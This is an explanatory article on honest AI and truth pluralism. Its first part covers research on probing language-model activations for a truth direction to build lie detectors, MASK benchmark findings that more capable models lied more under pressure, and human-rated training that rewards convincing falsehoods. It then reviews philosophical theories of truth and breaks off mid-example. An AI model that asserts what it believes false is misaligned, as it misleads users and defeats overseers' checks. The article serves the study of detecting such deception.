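# Whether honest AI requires one concept of truth or many

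## Honesty, lie detection and the search for truth inside a model

Honest AI is the aim of building artificial intelligence systems that say only what they believe. Most research on it concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn to predict text by training on enormous amounts of it. A language model can produce falsehoods as fluently as facts, and readers often cannot tell from the text whether the model lacked the right information or had it and stated something else. Since about 2022, researchers have therefore searched the numbers that models compute while processing a sentence for a pattern that separates true sentences from false ones. If one pattern did this for every subject, people could use it to build a lie detector. Later experiments have often found different patterns for different tasks, which casts doubt on whether a single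 detector could work for all of them.

### Honesty and truthfulness

Two standards are easy to run together here. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define them by what has to hold whenever a system makes a statement S:

- The system is honest if, whenever it states S, it believes S.
- The system is truthful if, whenever it states S, S is true.

They add a third property, being undeluded, which means that the system's beliefs are true. An honest and undeluded system is also truthful, because its statements match its beliefs and those beliefs are true. An honest system with false beliefs can still make false statements.

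The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives two examples of statements whose honesty and truth don't match. In the first, George tells Hillary that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction. The enemy has none, but George believes what he says, so he has made an honest error. In the second, from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, Pablo Ibbieta, a prisoner in the Spanish Civil War, wants to mislead the guards hunting his comrade Ramon Gris. He thinks Gris is staying with cousins, so he tells them Gris is in the cemetery. Gris happens to be there, and the guards arrest him. Ibbieta has told the truth by accident, but he has still lied on the traditional definition, which requires only that a speaker state something he believes is false and intend the listener to believe it.

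A fact-checker used to detect lies would wrongly flag George and wrongly pass Ibbieta. A lie detector has to compare a speaker's words with the speaker's beliefs, not with the state of the world.

The same is true of machines. *Representation Engineering* (2023) sorts a model's false statements into capability failures, where the model has the facts wrong, and dishonesty, where it has them right and asserts something else. Teaching a model more facts addresses only the capability failures. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured knowledge and honesty separately, using about 1,500 test cases that each pair a prompt giving the model a reason to lie with neutral questions about the same fact. It treated a consistent answer to the neutral questions as the model's belief, and a statement under pressure that contradicted that belief as a lie. Across 27 models, those trained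 with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (a correlation of −0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems, but they do show that a test of knowledge can't be used as a test of honesty.

This way of measuring belief assumes that the model's neutral answer is what it believes, so a model that told the same lie in both settings would pass as honest. To catch such a lie, researchers need evidence of the model's beliefs that does not depend on its answers. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, describes honesty as "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses to be true.

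Evans and colleagues took that difficulty as a reason to hold AI systems to truthfulness rather than honesty. Anyone who can check the facts can enforce truthfulness without first settling what it is for a machine to believe something. They also warned that if developers reward a system both for honesty and for some convenient falsehood, training may produce a system that sincerely believes the falsehood and so still counts as honest. In a forthcoming chapter announced in MINT's *Book Chapter*, N.G. Laskowski answers these objections and argues that conversational systems should be honest and not merely truthful. When nobody can check a claim, truthfulness can't be enforced, and comparing what a system says with what it believes may be the only test left.

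### Activations and linear probes

To process a sentence, a language model splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the numbers from the layer below to compute a new list of numbers, called activations, for every token. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) examines two models that each have 32 layers, with 4,096 activations per token at each layer. Researchers usually take the activations at the sentence's last word or closing full stop, because those at earlier tokens don't reflect the whole statement.

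Nobody assigned meanings to these numbers, so researchers use a second, much simpler program to find out what information they carry. A linear probe computes

score = w·h + b

where h is the list of activations and w is a list of weights of the same length. The expression w·h means: multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results. The constant b shifts the threshold, so that a score above zero counts as "true" and one below zero as "false". Suppose a model had three activations instead of 4,096, with h = (2, −1, 3), w = (0.5, 1, −0.2) and b = 0.1. The score is 1 − 1 − 0.6 + 0.1 = −0.5, and the probe classes the statement as false. Many researchers also convert the score into a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)), which here gives about 0.38, and treat the result as a probability.

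We can picture each list h as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions and w as an arrow in that space. The score depends on how far along the arrow the point lies. If true statements lie further along than false ones, the line through the arrow is a truth direction.

Training a probe requires labelled examples, such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba" (true) and "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34" (false). Researchers run each statement through the model, without changing the model, and store the activations from one layer. Logistic regression, a standard procedure, then adjusts the probe's weights w and offset b until the true statements score high and the false ones low. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) use a simpler method, setting w to the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones. Either kind of probe must be tested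 on statements outside its training set, because a probe with thousands of weights and only a few hundred training statements can fit almost any labels, including random ones.

A lie detector has to track what the model believes, but the labels used to train the probe record what is true. Researchers therefore choose statements that the model almost certainly judges correctly, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four," one of Marks and Tegmark's false examples. The label for such a statement matches both the truth and the model's belief, so we can't tell from the training data whether the probe would still track belief where the model is mistaken.

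An accurate probe also doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cognitive Dissonance* that information can be present in a model's activations without affecting its output.

### Scoring a probe

A probe's accuracy, the share of statements it classifies correctly, depends on the threshold chosen. Researchers therefore often report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one.

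Suppose a probe gives two true statements scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones scores of 0.6 and 0.1. The true statement scores higher in three of the four possible true-false pairs (0.9 against 0.6, 0.9 against 0.1, and 0.4 against 0.1) and lower in one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75. A probe that ranks every true statement above every false one gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5. A result well below 0.5 means that the probe ranks statements backwards, which is a sign that it has detected some difference between true and false ones.

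Azaria and Mitchell tested one of their classifiers on sentences that a model had generated itself. With the usual threshold of 0.5, it reached only 62% accuracy. It classed about 70% of the sentences as true, when just under half of them were. But it still ranked true sentences above false ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.76, and raising the threshold to about 0.87 brought accuracy to 71%.

### The hope of a truth direction, 2022–2023

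In December 2022 Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, set out to find truth in a model's activations with no labels at all. They relied on logic instead: a statement and its negation cannot both be true. For each yes–no question they wrote one version answered "Yes" and one answered "No". They subtracted the average activations of each group, so that a probe could not succeed just by detecting which word came last. Then they searched for a linear probe whose probabilities for the two versions, p⁺ and p⁻, made this quantity small:

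[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term grows when the two probabilities don't add up to one, and the right-hand term grows when neither is close to zero. A probe that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly consistent but has a loss of 0.25, compared with 0.01 for one that outputs 0.9 and 0.1.

That formula contains no facts about the world, yet the resulting probes answered 71.2% of questions correctly, averaged over ten datasets and five models. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and probes trained with labels gave 83.7%. The method cannot tell which end of its direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues counted whichever reading scored better. When they put wrongly answered questions before the real one, the direct answers of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% correct, while the probe stayed above 80%. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8%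 across the datasets, which they took as a sign that models may have a "task-agnostic" representation of truth. The probe did poorly on GPT-J, with 61.7% correct. GPT-J was the only model in the set that generates text word by word, as today's chatbots do.

Azaria and Mitchell, who first posted their paper in April 2023, returned to using labels and tested whether a classifier trained on some topics would work on another. They collected 6,084 true and false statements on cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts, then trained the classifier on a model's activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B. Accuracy varied widely by topic; with Llama 2 it was 92% on cities and 69% on chemical elements. The result supports the idea that activations carry information about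 truth across topics. It does not show that the information lies along one direction, because the classifier was a small neural network rather than a linear probe.

In October 2023, Marks and Tegmark asked whether language models have a unified representation of truth across different topics and sentence forms. They used simple, uncontroversial statements about cities, Spanish vocabulary and the sizes of numbers, along with versions containing "not", "and" and "or". In the two larger Llama 2 models they studied, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified Spanish translations as true or false with more than 95% accuracy. These two kinds of sentence seem to share little apart from being true or false.

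A truth direction may only track how probable text is, since true text may be more likely. Negated statements can distinguish truth from probability. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model rates France as the most probable country, which makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark trained probes to separate probable from improbable text, and these probes did worse than chance on datasets of negated statements. They also tried steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations to see whether its behaviour changes. They learned a truth direction from statements about cities and added it to the activations for false Spanish translations. This moved the 13-billion-parameter model 85% of the way from its usual verdict on false statements to its usual verdict on true ones.

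This is the best of the early evidence, but Marks and Tegmark acknowledge its limits. Tests on simple facts cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed". In the middle layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the truth directions for statements about cities and for the negations of those statements were nearly at right angles, and they aligned only in later layers. None of the three studies examined lying, despite the title of Azaria and Mitchell's paper. Burns and colleagues knew of no suitable test for it, and Marks and Tegmark deliberately left deception out.

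Later work has supported part of the hope. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Linear probes on the middle layers could usually still recover the right answer. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) treat linear separation of true from false as an established finding and ask how it arises.

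### Overseeing claims that people cannot check

The practical interest in this work comes from the limits of human supervision. Developers commonly train models by having people rate their answers. Burns and colleagues observe that this rewards text that looks true to the raters, so a model may learn to produce convincing falsehoods where raters cannot tell true from false. The problem grows as models become more capable. Evans and colleagues compare future human judges to a hunter-gatherer assessing the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs, and they suggest "some analogue of a lie detector test" as one possible solution.

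Such a detector would apply a probe to the model's own assertions and raise an alarm when the model asserts something that the probe scores as false. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model asked whether the musician Sting is a police officer put 70% on "yes", while a probe on its activations gave that answer a 10% chance of being correct. But an alarm would not necessarily mean that the model had lied. In the two older models that they tested, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, most disagreements between the model's answer and the probe arose where one of them was uncertain. Only one of their three datasets contained many cases in which both were confident and only the probe was right, and even those cases do not show that the model intended to mislead.

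The training data pose a harder problem. Researchers need the probe most for claims that nobody can check, but training it requires labels, which exist only for checkable claims. They would have to train it on subjects such as geography and arithmetic, then rely on it to assess a model's claim that a new drug or its own code is safe. This works only if the probe has learned to detect something that all these subjects share.

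### The argument from fragmentation

Overseers would like a general honesty signal, meaning one measurement of a model's internals that would reveal dishonesty on any subject and in any situation. There is a short argument that they cannot have one.

1. A general honesty signal needs one representation of truth.
2. Language models have many representations of truth.
3. So there can be no general honesty signal.

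The argument for the opening premise starts from the definition of a lie as a statement the speaker believes to be false. To catch lies on any subject, a detector must establish what the model believes on any subject, so it must find whatever in the activations marks a statement as true. A single detector for all subjects therefore seems to need a single marker of truth that is present in all of them.

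The claim that models have many representations of truth is based on experiments. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on different tasks have different truth directions. These directions are roughly at right angles, so moving a statement's activations along one leaves its score on the others almost unchanged. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) finds both domain-specific directions and general ones.

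Both premises can be questioned. A general signal may not need one representation, since a single procedure could draw on several. And even if models have many truth directions, they might also have one common to every task, in which case the conclusion would not follow. Both premises raise an older philosophical question about whether truth itself is one thing, the same in arithmetic as in ethics, or several.

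## Philosophical arguments for one kind of truth or several

Philosophers have traditionally looked for one thing that makes statements true, whatever the statements are about. Truth pluralists think this was a mistake. On their view, "The cat is on the mat", "7 + 5 = 12" and "Murder is wrong" may all be true, but in different ways. William James suggested something similar in lectures published in 1907, and Crispin Wright revived the idea in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992). A pluralist can hold that moral and arithmetical truths are both absolute, so pluralism differs from relativism, the view that what is true varies with the person or culture judging it.

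### The word, the concept and the property

Someone who asks whether truth is one thing or several could be asking about the word "true", the concept that the word expresses, or the property that true statements have. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pluralist Theories of Truth* explains the difference with an analogy from the philosopher William Alston:

- The word is "water", which we apply to the liquid in a bottle.
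- The concept is what any competent user of the word understands, namely that water is a clear, tasteless liquid that runs through rivers and comes out of taps.
- The property is what being water consists in, which is being H₂O.

People had the concept of water long before anyone discovered its chemical composition. Similarly, someone might use the word "true" competently without knowing what truth consists in.

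A philosopher can therefore be a monist about the concept of truth and a pluralist about the property. Crispin Wright, for example, holds that everyone who says "true" expresses the same concept, but that what makes a statement fall under it varies with the subject matter. A philosopher can also be a pluralist about the concept and a monist about the property. Cory Wright's *On the Functionalization of Pluralist Approaches to Truth* (2005) quotes Alston, who contrasts a minimal concept of truth, which contains little more than the rule that "p" is true if and only if p, with a richer concept of correspondence to reality. Both could be concepts of a single property, as "water" and "H₂O" express two concepts of one substance.

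Most of the debate is about whether truth is one property or several. Few philosophers think the word "true" has several meanings. If it were ambiguous in the way "bank" is, "Everything Socrates said is true" would have no clear meaning when Socrates had talked about both the weather and set theory. Crispin Wright, in *A Plurality of Pluralisms*, considers a subtler possibility, that "true" stretches its meaning as "fix" does when we talk of fixing dinner, a race or a car, but he doubts that this would lead to an interesting pluralism.

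### Four positions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pluralist Theories of Truth* (2012) distinguishes four positions on how many truth properties there are and whether all true sentences share one.

| Position | How many truth properties are there? | Do all true sentences share one? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong monism | Exactly one | Yes |
| Moderate monism | At least one | Yes |
| Moderate pluralism | More than one | Yes |
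| Strong pluralism | More than one | No |

"Snow is white" might be true because it corresponds to the facts, and "Speeding is illegal" because it fits the body of law. If the two sentences have no truth property in common, strong pluralism is correct. If they also have a more general truth property that all true sentences share, moderate pluralism is correct. Moderate monism is then correct too, because it requires only that all true sentences share one truth property and leaves open whether there are others. Anyone who accepts moderate pluralism therefore has to accept moderate monism. Only strong pluralists deny that all truths share a truth property, so only their view would leave a general truth detector with no common property to detect.

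Strong pluralism runs into trouble quickly. Take whatever truth properties the strong pluralist accepts, call them F₁ to Fₙ, and define a new one:

p has F_U if and only if p has F₁, or F₂, or … or Fₙ

Every true sentence has F_U, because it has at least one property on the list. Listing the properties therefore seems to be enough to commit the strong pluralist to a universal truth property. Philosophers call this the instability challenge.

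Nikolaj Pedersen has offered pluralists two replies. First, they can deny that F_U is a genuine property. On a "sparse" view of properties, things share a property only if they are alike in some way, as even numbers are alike in being divisible by two. Things that each satisfy one of a long list of alternatives need not be alike in any way. Second, pluralists who take an "abundant" view, on which any such list defines a property, can accept F_U but reply that it is less fundamental than the properties on the list, since a sentence has F_U only by having one of them. This second reply gives up strong pluralism but keeps much of its appeal, because a property made merely by joining others with "or" explains very little, and most monists had hoped that truth would be a property that explains more.

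Most prominent pluralists are moderates. In *From one to many*, Wyatt and Lynch count Crispin Wright, Michael Lynch and Douglas Edwards as moderates and name Aaron Cotnoir as the main defender of the strong view. Wyatt took a position close to Cotnoir's in *Pluralism and the Absence of Truth* (2014), arguing that truth itself does not exist but that there are many substantive "truth-like" properties whose natures philosophers should try to discover.

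### The scope problem

The main argument for pluralism starts from the failures of older theories. Three candidates for the property of truth come up repeatedly:

- Correspondence: a statement is true if it matches the way things are. "The cat is on the mat" is true if the cat in question is on the mat in question.
- Coherence: a statement is true if it belongs to a system of beliefs that are consistent and support one another.
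- Superassertibility, a notion of Crispin Wright's: a statement is true if someone could, at least in principle, gather enough information to justify asserting it, and no further information would undermine that justification.

Correspondence fits statements about cats and mats well. Lynch, an American philosopher, explains the match causally. Our concept of a cat refers to cats because, roughly, cats cause us to think of them under the right conditions. But numbers don't cause anything, and it is hard to see how moral wrongness could. Crispin Wright adds the case of comedy. We say it is true that a joke is funny without supposing there are comic facts "out there" for our sense of humour to detect.

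Coherence seems to be a better account of truth in law. Lynch argues that a proposition such as "Segregation is illegal" is true because it fits the constitution, the statutes and past judicial decisions, since there is no concrete object, "The Law", for it to match. In other areas, coherence is far too easy to achieve. Lynch gives the example of someone who believes four things: God exists, God wrote the Bible, God is never wrong, and the Bible says that God exists and is never wrong. These beliefs support one another very well, but that does not make them true.

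Superassertibility fails wherever a claim may be true even though no evidence could support it. The number of dinosaurs alive at some moment 100 million years ago was either odd or even, but probably no investigation could give anyone a reason to assert either answer.

Each theory of truth is plausible for some subjects and implausible for others, a pattern Lynch calls the scope problem. Cory Wright illustrates it with ten very different sentences and finds no obvious common denominator among them. They include "7 + 5 = 12", "Murder is wrong", "Bellerophon was the rider of the winged Pegasus" and a claim linking reduced activity in certain dopamine receptors to an inability to feel pleasure.

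Pluralists conclude that the older theories were right about some subjects and wrong to generalise. Their reasoning has three premises.

1. Statements about physical objects, numbers, morals and jokes can all be true.
2. There is something that being true consists in, beyond what the concept of truth tells us.
3. No single property explains truth for all of these subjects.
4. So different properties explain it for different subjects.

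The case for the opening premise is largely grammatical. "Eating meat is wrong" behaves like any other statement, since we can negate it, put it after "if", and say "I used to think that eating meat was wrong, but I was mistaken." Some philosophers still reject the premise for particular subjects. Expressivists about ethics, for instance, think moral sentences express attitudes and do not describe anything.

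The claim that no single property can account for all truths is harder to support, because the evidence for it is a record of failed attempts, and the right theory may not have been found yet. Pluralism also faces the difficulties of the failed theories. A pluralist who uses correspondence for physics and coherence for ethics needs a workable version of each, and philosophers have not agreed on a satisfactory version of either.

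### Replies from monists and deflationists

Monists can accept all the variety that pluralists describe and still deny that there are several kinds of truth. W.V. Quine and, later, Mark Sainsbury argued that "This tree is an oak" and "Burning live cats is cruel" differ because trees differ from cruelty, and that we don't need two kinds of truth to explain this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry compares truth to scoring a goal in soccer. A player can score from a corner kick or off an opponent's foot, but that doesn't mean there are several properties of scoring a goal. According to the entry, pluralists had not adequately answered this objection by 2018.

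A pluralist might answer that truth itself behaves differently from one subject to another. A claim about dinosaurs can be true even if no possible evidence could establish it, while a joke cannot be funny if nobody could ever have reason to find it funny. But a monist can also explain this difference through the subject matter, since being funny depends on how people respond and having been a dinosaur does not. The variety of true sentences is therefore not enough to establish pluralism. Pluralists also need to show that we understand something better by attributing the variety to truth itself.

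Other philosophers defend correspondence by loosening it. Gila Sher argues in *Functional Pluralism* (2005) that Lynch's case against correspondence in law assumes that only concrete, mind-independent objects can make a statement true. Lynch points out that people make laws, but Sher replies that people also make tables, and truths about tables are standard cases of correspondence. A statement that driving at 65 miles per hour is legal in California could be true because of what is written in a statute book. Sher's view is a moderate pluralism in which truth is always correspondence, but correspondence takes different forms. Physical statements correspond to the physical structure of the world, and logical statements correspond to its formal structure. The difficulty is saying what these forms have in common without making "correspondence" just another word for truth.

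Deflationists reject the second premise, that truth has an underlying nature. They think there is nothing more to truth than the rule that "p" is true if and only if p, or something close to it. On their view, we have the word "true" because it saves effort. For example, it lets us endorse everything Socrates said without repeating it all. If truth has no underlying nature, there is no theory of that nature that could fail to cover ethics, so the scope problem disappears.

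Some deflationists, such as A.J. Ayer and Frank Ramsey, doubted that truth was a property. Others, such as Paul Horwich, accept that it is a property but call it insubstantial. Wyatt and Lynch identify at least five possible meanings of "insubstantial", for example that the ordinary concept of truth reveals its whole nature, that facts about truth's nature explain nothing, or that truth is merely a logical property. Horwich is a monist by the definitions in the table, although the one property he accepts is insubstantial.

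Pluralists usually reply that truth is a standard for belief. If I believe that the shop is open but it has closed early, my belief is incorrect, however good my reasons. Deflationists can state this standard without mentioning truth by saying that it is correct to believe that the shop is open if and only if the shop is open. They can say the same for every other belief, and they see the word "true" as just a convenient way of covering all these cases at once. Crispin Wright thinks this leaves out what meeting the standard consists in, but he admits that his dislike of deflationism may be partly "a matter of temperament". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes winning over deflationists as one of the central challenges for pluralists. Deflationism is the simpler theory, so pluralists need to find something that only a richer notion of truth can explain.

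### Crispin Wright's minimalism

If truth consists in different things for different subjects, we need some reason to call all of them truth. Crispin Wright requires any acceptable pluralist theory to explain this unity, and says that a theory that cannot has "lost the subject matter". He explains it by holding that there is one concept of truth, which we can identify through its connections with other concepts such as belief, assertion and justification. He states these connections as a list of "platitudes", principles that we can know by reflection alone. In the following versions, a proposition is what a sentence states.

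- Transparency: to assert a proposition is to present it as true, and to believe or doubt it is to believe or doubt that it is true.
- Equivalence: the proposition that p is true if and only if p.
- Embedding: if a proposition can be true or false, so can its negation and its combinations with other such propositions.
- Straight talking: a true proposition "tells it like it is".
- Contrast: a proposition can be true but not justified, or justified but not true.
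- Stability: a proposition that is ever true is always true, once we adjust for tense.
- Absoluteness: truth does not come in degrees.

Wright called his view minimalism because it holds that a predicate needs only certain very general features to count as a truth predicate. The view allows for pluralism because what else truth involves may differ from one domain, or subject area, to another.

To test whether a property is a truth property, we replace "true" with the property's name throughout the list of platitudes and see whether they still hold. With correspondence, for example, Contrast becomes "A proposition can correspond to the facts but not be justified, and vice versa", which seems right. With superassertibility, Equivalence becomes "The proposition that p is superassertible if and only if p". This is plausible for comedy, since it is plausible that a joke is funny if and only if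 someone could come to have lasting reason to say so. It fails for palaeontology, because the number of dinosaurs could have been even without anyone being able to find evidence of it. Superassertibility can therefore be a truth property for comedy but not for palaeontology.

To count as truth, a property must satisfy every platitude about truth. Games are different, at least on Ludwig Wittgenstein's account, in which chess, croquet and war games resemble one another in various ways but do not all meet one set of conditions.

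Edwards objects that the test faces a dilemma. If the platitudes cover all subjects at once, superassertibility does not satisfy them, and perhaps nothing does except truth itself. If they are restricted to one subject, they become controversial claims about that subject and are no longer platitudes. Wright replies that the wording can stay general while the range of propositions under discussion changes. "A proposition can be true but not justified" is no more controversial in a conversation about comedy than in one about physics. Wright agrees that it is controversial whether superassertibility can stand in for truth in that conversation, and that showing it can takes philosophical argument.

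The list is also open to dispute. Wolfgang Künne, for instance, thinks that Stability is false. The fact that everyone finds a claim obvious is a poor reason to include it, since it was once a platitude that whales are big fish.

A different objection, from Lynch, is that we seem to have one general aim in inquiry, to believe what is true, and a general aim seems to require a general property. If there were only truth-in-ethics, truth-in-physics and so on, we would have many aims. Wright answers that the concept of truth already includes the aim, so any property that satisfies the concept inherits it. On his view, we want our beliefs to fall under the concept, and they can do so in different ways. The answer seems good, but it brings Wright closer to monism. All true propositions fall under the concept of truth, and Wright himself says we can count this as a property in the abundant sense.

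### Lynch's functionalism

In Lynch's own theory, truth is unified by a role that different properties can fill. He compares truth to being a head of state. Fidel Castro led a communist state and Bill Clinton was an elected president, but "head of state" meant the same thing for both, and each counted as one because of the job he did. Functionalists in the philosophy of mind similarly define pain by its causes and effects, so different physical states could be pain in different creatures.

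We can set out the theory in four steps.

**Collect the truisms.** Lynch's early list had more than a dozen entries, including "Every proposition has a negation" and "Honest people typically speak the truth". In his book *Truth as One and Many* (2009) he picked out three as central:

- Objectivity: a belief is true if and only if things are as the believer takes them to be.
- Norm of belief: it is, at first sight, correct to believe a proposition if and only if it is true.
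- End of inquiry: when we inquire into something, it is worth aiming at true beliefs, unless other considerations outweigh this.

Lynch thinks that someone who rejected most of these truisms would be talking about something other than truth. But ordinary speakers need not have thought about them. As *Truth in English and elsewhere* explains the theory, having the concept of truth requires only a disposition to believe the truisms once one understands them.

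Replacing "true" with X turns each truism into a condition on X. Objectivity, for example, becomes "A belief is X if and only if things are as the believer takes them to be". Together, these conditions define the truth role.

A property plays the truth role for a group of propositions if the conditions hold for every proposition in the group when that property replaces X. Lynch suggests that causal correspondence plays this role for propositions about everyday physical objects. For moral propositions, he proposes a form of coherence, modelled on superassertibility, that requires a proposition to keep fitting our beliefs as they improve.

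**Define truth by the role.** A proposition is true if and only if it has a property that plays the truth role. In symbols:

p is true ↔ ∃X (X plays the truth role in p's domain, and p has X)

The symbol ∃X means "there is some property X such that". "The cat is wet" and "Cruelty is wrong" both satisfy this definition, but through different properties. All truths therefore have something in common, which Lynch can use to explain how a valid argument preserves truth even when its premises come from different domains.

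Lynch has developed the framework more fully than its details. Shapiro (2009), in a review of *Truth as One and Many*, notes that the book offers only two properties to play the role of truth, and none for mathematics. The causal account of correspondence doesn't even cover much of the physical world. For example, "My tire is inflated with nitrogen" may be true, but nitrogen nearly always surrounds us and seldom causes us to think of it.

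Coherence doesn't easily explain mathematical truth either. Shapiro considers the proposition that there are infinitely many prime numbers. If it is true because it coheres with the usual axioms of arithmetic, those axioms must be consistent. But their consistency is itself a mathematical claim, so for it to be true by coherence, it must cohere with some stronger system, which must also be consistent. By Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent formal system of the relevant kind can prove its own consistency, so the chain of stronger systems never reaches one that can.

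Truth could be whichever property plays the truth role in a given domain, in which case it is correspondence in one domain and something else in another. Or it could be the more abstract property of having some property that plays that role. Lynch at first chose the abstract property because it keeps truth unified. He later came to think that this property does not itself satisfy the truisms, and so fails his own test for being truth. Crispin Wright is not convinced that it fails, but he objects that truth is not a functional property of propositions in the way that being a kidney is a functional property of organs. Kidneys themselves filter blood, whereas the properties of true propositions, rather than the propositions themselves, play the truth role.

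### Manifestation, and whether functionalism is monism

In his 2009 book, Lynch changed the theory so that truth is the property that essentially has the features described in the truisms, and other properties "manifest" it. A property manifests truth if its features include all of truth's essential features. If correspondence to the facts has all of these features, at least for propositions about physical objects, then corresponding to the facts is one way of being true.

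Lynch compares this to how being scarlet is one way of being red, although he does not think the relations are the same. One difference is that nothing can be both scarlet and crimson all over, while a proposition about a cat can be superassertible and also correspond to the facts. Yet only correspondence is supposed to make propositions in that domain true.

Crispin Wright argues that Lynch's new definition very nearly refutes itself. If Lynch is right, truth is by nature something that several different properties can manifest. Correspondence lacks this feature, since superassertibility does not manifest correspondence. Correspondence therefore lacks an essential feature of truth and, by Lynch's definition, cannot manifest truth. Lynch responded by counting only the features that belong to our concept of truth. Wright then asks which features those are. If careful reflection on the truisms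 reveals that different properties can satisfy them, that feature belongs to the concept and the problem returns. If we exclude whatever takes careful reflection to discover, a supposed fact about the nature of truth depends on how clever we are.

The objection damages Lynch's definition more than the general idea, which we can also express without it. Edwards compares truth with winning. In chess you win by checkmating your opponent, and in soccer by scoring more goals, but winning is the same property in both. Likewise, there might be one property of being true and different ways of getting it:

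- If you are playing chess and you checkmate your opponent, you have won.
- If you are discussing morals and you say something superassertible, you have said something true.

Wright considers this the best account so far of how a local property could make a proposition true. He also notes that anyone who knows chess accepts the conditional about checkmate, while plenty of people who understand morality would reject the one about superassertibility. The analogy shows how one property could have many grounds, but it gives no reason to think that truth does.

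A theory with one property of truth and many ways of getting it sounds like monism. Cory Wright raised this objection to Lynch's earlier version, arguing that functionalists recognise only one way for a proposition to be true, which is to have the property of being true. Their theory is then a form of monism and must compete with traditional ones, such as a correspondence theory that allows several types of correspondence. Lynch's later version is open to the same objection, since he says there that truth is a single property.

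Whether the complaint succeeds depends on what counts as a truth property. If correspondence and coherence count as truth properties in the domains where they make claims true, functionalism is a moderate pluralism. If only the general property counts, it is a strong monism. The choice of label matters little, because under either description all truths share a property and what makes them true varies by domain.

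### Dividing discourse into domains

All of these theories need a way to decide which domain a proposition belongs to. Without one, we can't tell whether the proposition must correspond to something, cohere with something or be superassertible in order to be true.

Lynch sorts propositions into domains by the concepts in them. "Two is even" belongs to mathematics because it consists of mathematical concepts, and we can tell mathematical concepts from moral ones by the kinds of properties they are about. He also held that every atomic proposition, meaning one that does not contain other propositions joined by words such as "and" or "if", belongs to exactly one domain. Otherwise, a proposition might have the property needed for truth in one domain but lack the one needed in another, and so be both true and not true.

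Many atomic propositions do not fit. Sher's example is "Causing pain is bad", which combines a physical concept, a mental one and a moral one. Another, from Marian David, is "Immoral acts happen in space-time". Philosophers have suggested several ways of dealing with such cases:

- Lynch proposed rewriting them. "Causing pain is bad" might become "We ought not cause pain", which looks purely moral. It is unclear whether the two sentences mean the same, or whether every mixed sentence has a purer equivalent.
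- The predicate could decide. "The Mona Lisa is beautiful" would be an aesthetic claim because "is beautiful" is an aesthetic predicate, even though the Mona Lisa is a physical object.
- Sher gives up classifying whole propositions. "Causing", "pain" and "bad" each relate to the world in their own way, and the truth of the sentence depends on all three relations together.

Lynch later suggested that pluralists could do without domains and consider each proposition individually. Wyatt, in *Domains, plural truth, and mixed atomic propositions*, argues that they then could not explain why a particular proposition needs one property rather than another to be true. They would have to refer to the kinds of concept in the proposition, and grouping propositions by kinds of concept would sort them into domains again.

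Wyatt's solution lets a proposition belong to several domains but allows only one property to make it true. Correspondence is the default. If a proposition contains even one concept of a kind that can't represent an independent reality, it needs some form of coherence instead. His example is "Charlie is delicious", where Charlie is a beet. The proposition belongs to the domains of both physical objects and taste. Deliciousness is plausibly not a feature of the world that our minds simply represent, so the proposition cannot be true by correspondence.

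This rule gives an answer in every case, but other rules give different answers. "Immoral acts happen in space-time" has a physical predicate, so if the predicate determines how a proposition is true, this one is true by correspondence. It also contains the concept of immorality, so by Wyatt's rule it is true by coherence if moral concepts do not represent an independent reality. Pluralists need a reason to prefer one rule to the other besides the fact that it gives an answer.

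The choice is more serious in science because, as Shapiro observes, statements about physical objects are full of mathematics. Shapiro's example is that the acceleration due to gravity near the earth's surface is 9.8 metres per second per second. Many pluralists doubt that mathematical concepts represent anything to which our minds respond. If they are right, Wyatt's rule implies that the statement about gravity and almost every other quantitative statement in physics are true by coherence, even though correspondence seemed to work best for the physical world.

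## Reasoning that combines different subjects

Even if pluralists could assign every simple sentence to a domain, they would still have to explain how sentences from different domains can combine in an argument. Lynch's *Three Forms of Pluralism about Truth* (2008) gives an example: jailing people without charge violates their rights, and this person is in jail without charge, so someone has violated this person's rights. The second premise is factual, while the conclusion is moral or legal. If facts and moral claims are true in different ways, it is unclear why true premises should guarantee a true conclusion. This problem is the strongest argument that all truths have something in common.

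### The wet and funny cat

The philosopher Christine Tappolet made the point in a two-page paper in 1997. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with this argument:

1. This cat is wet.
2. This cat is funny.
3. So this cat is wet and funny.

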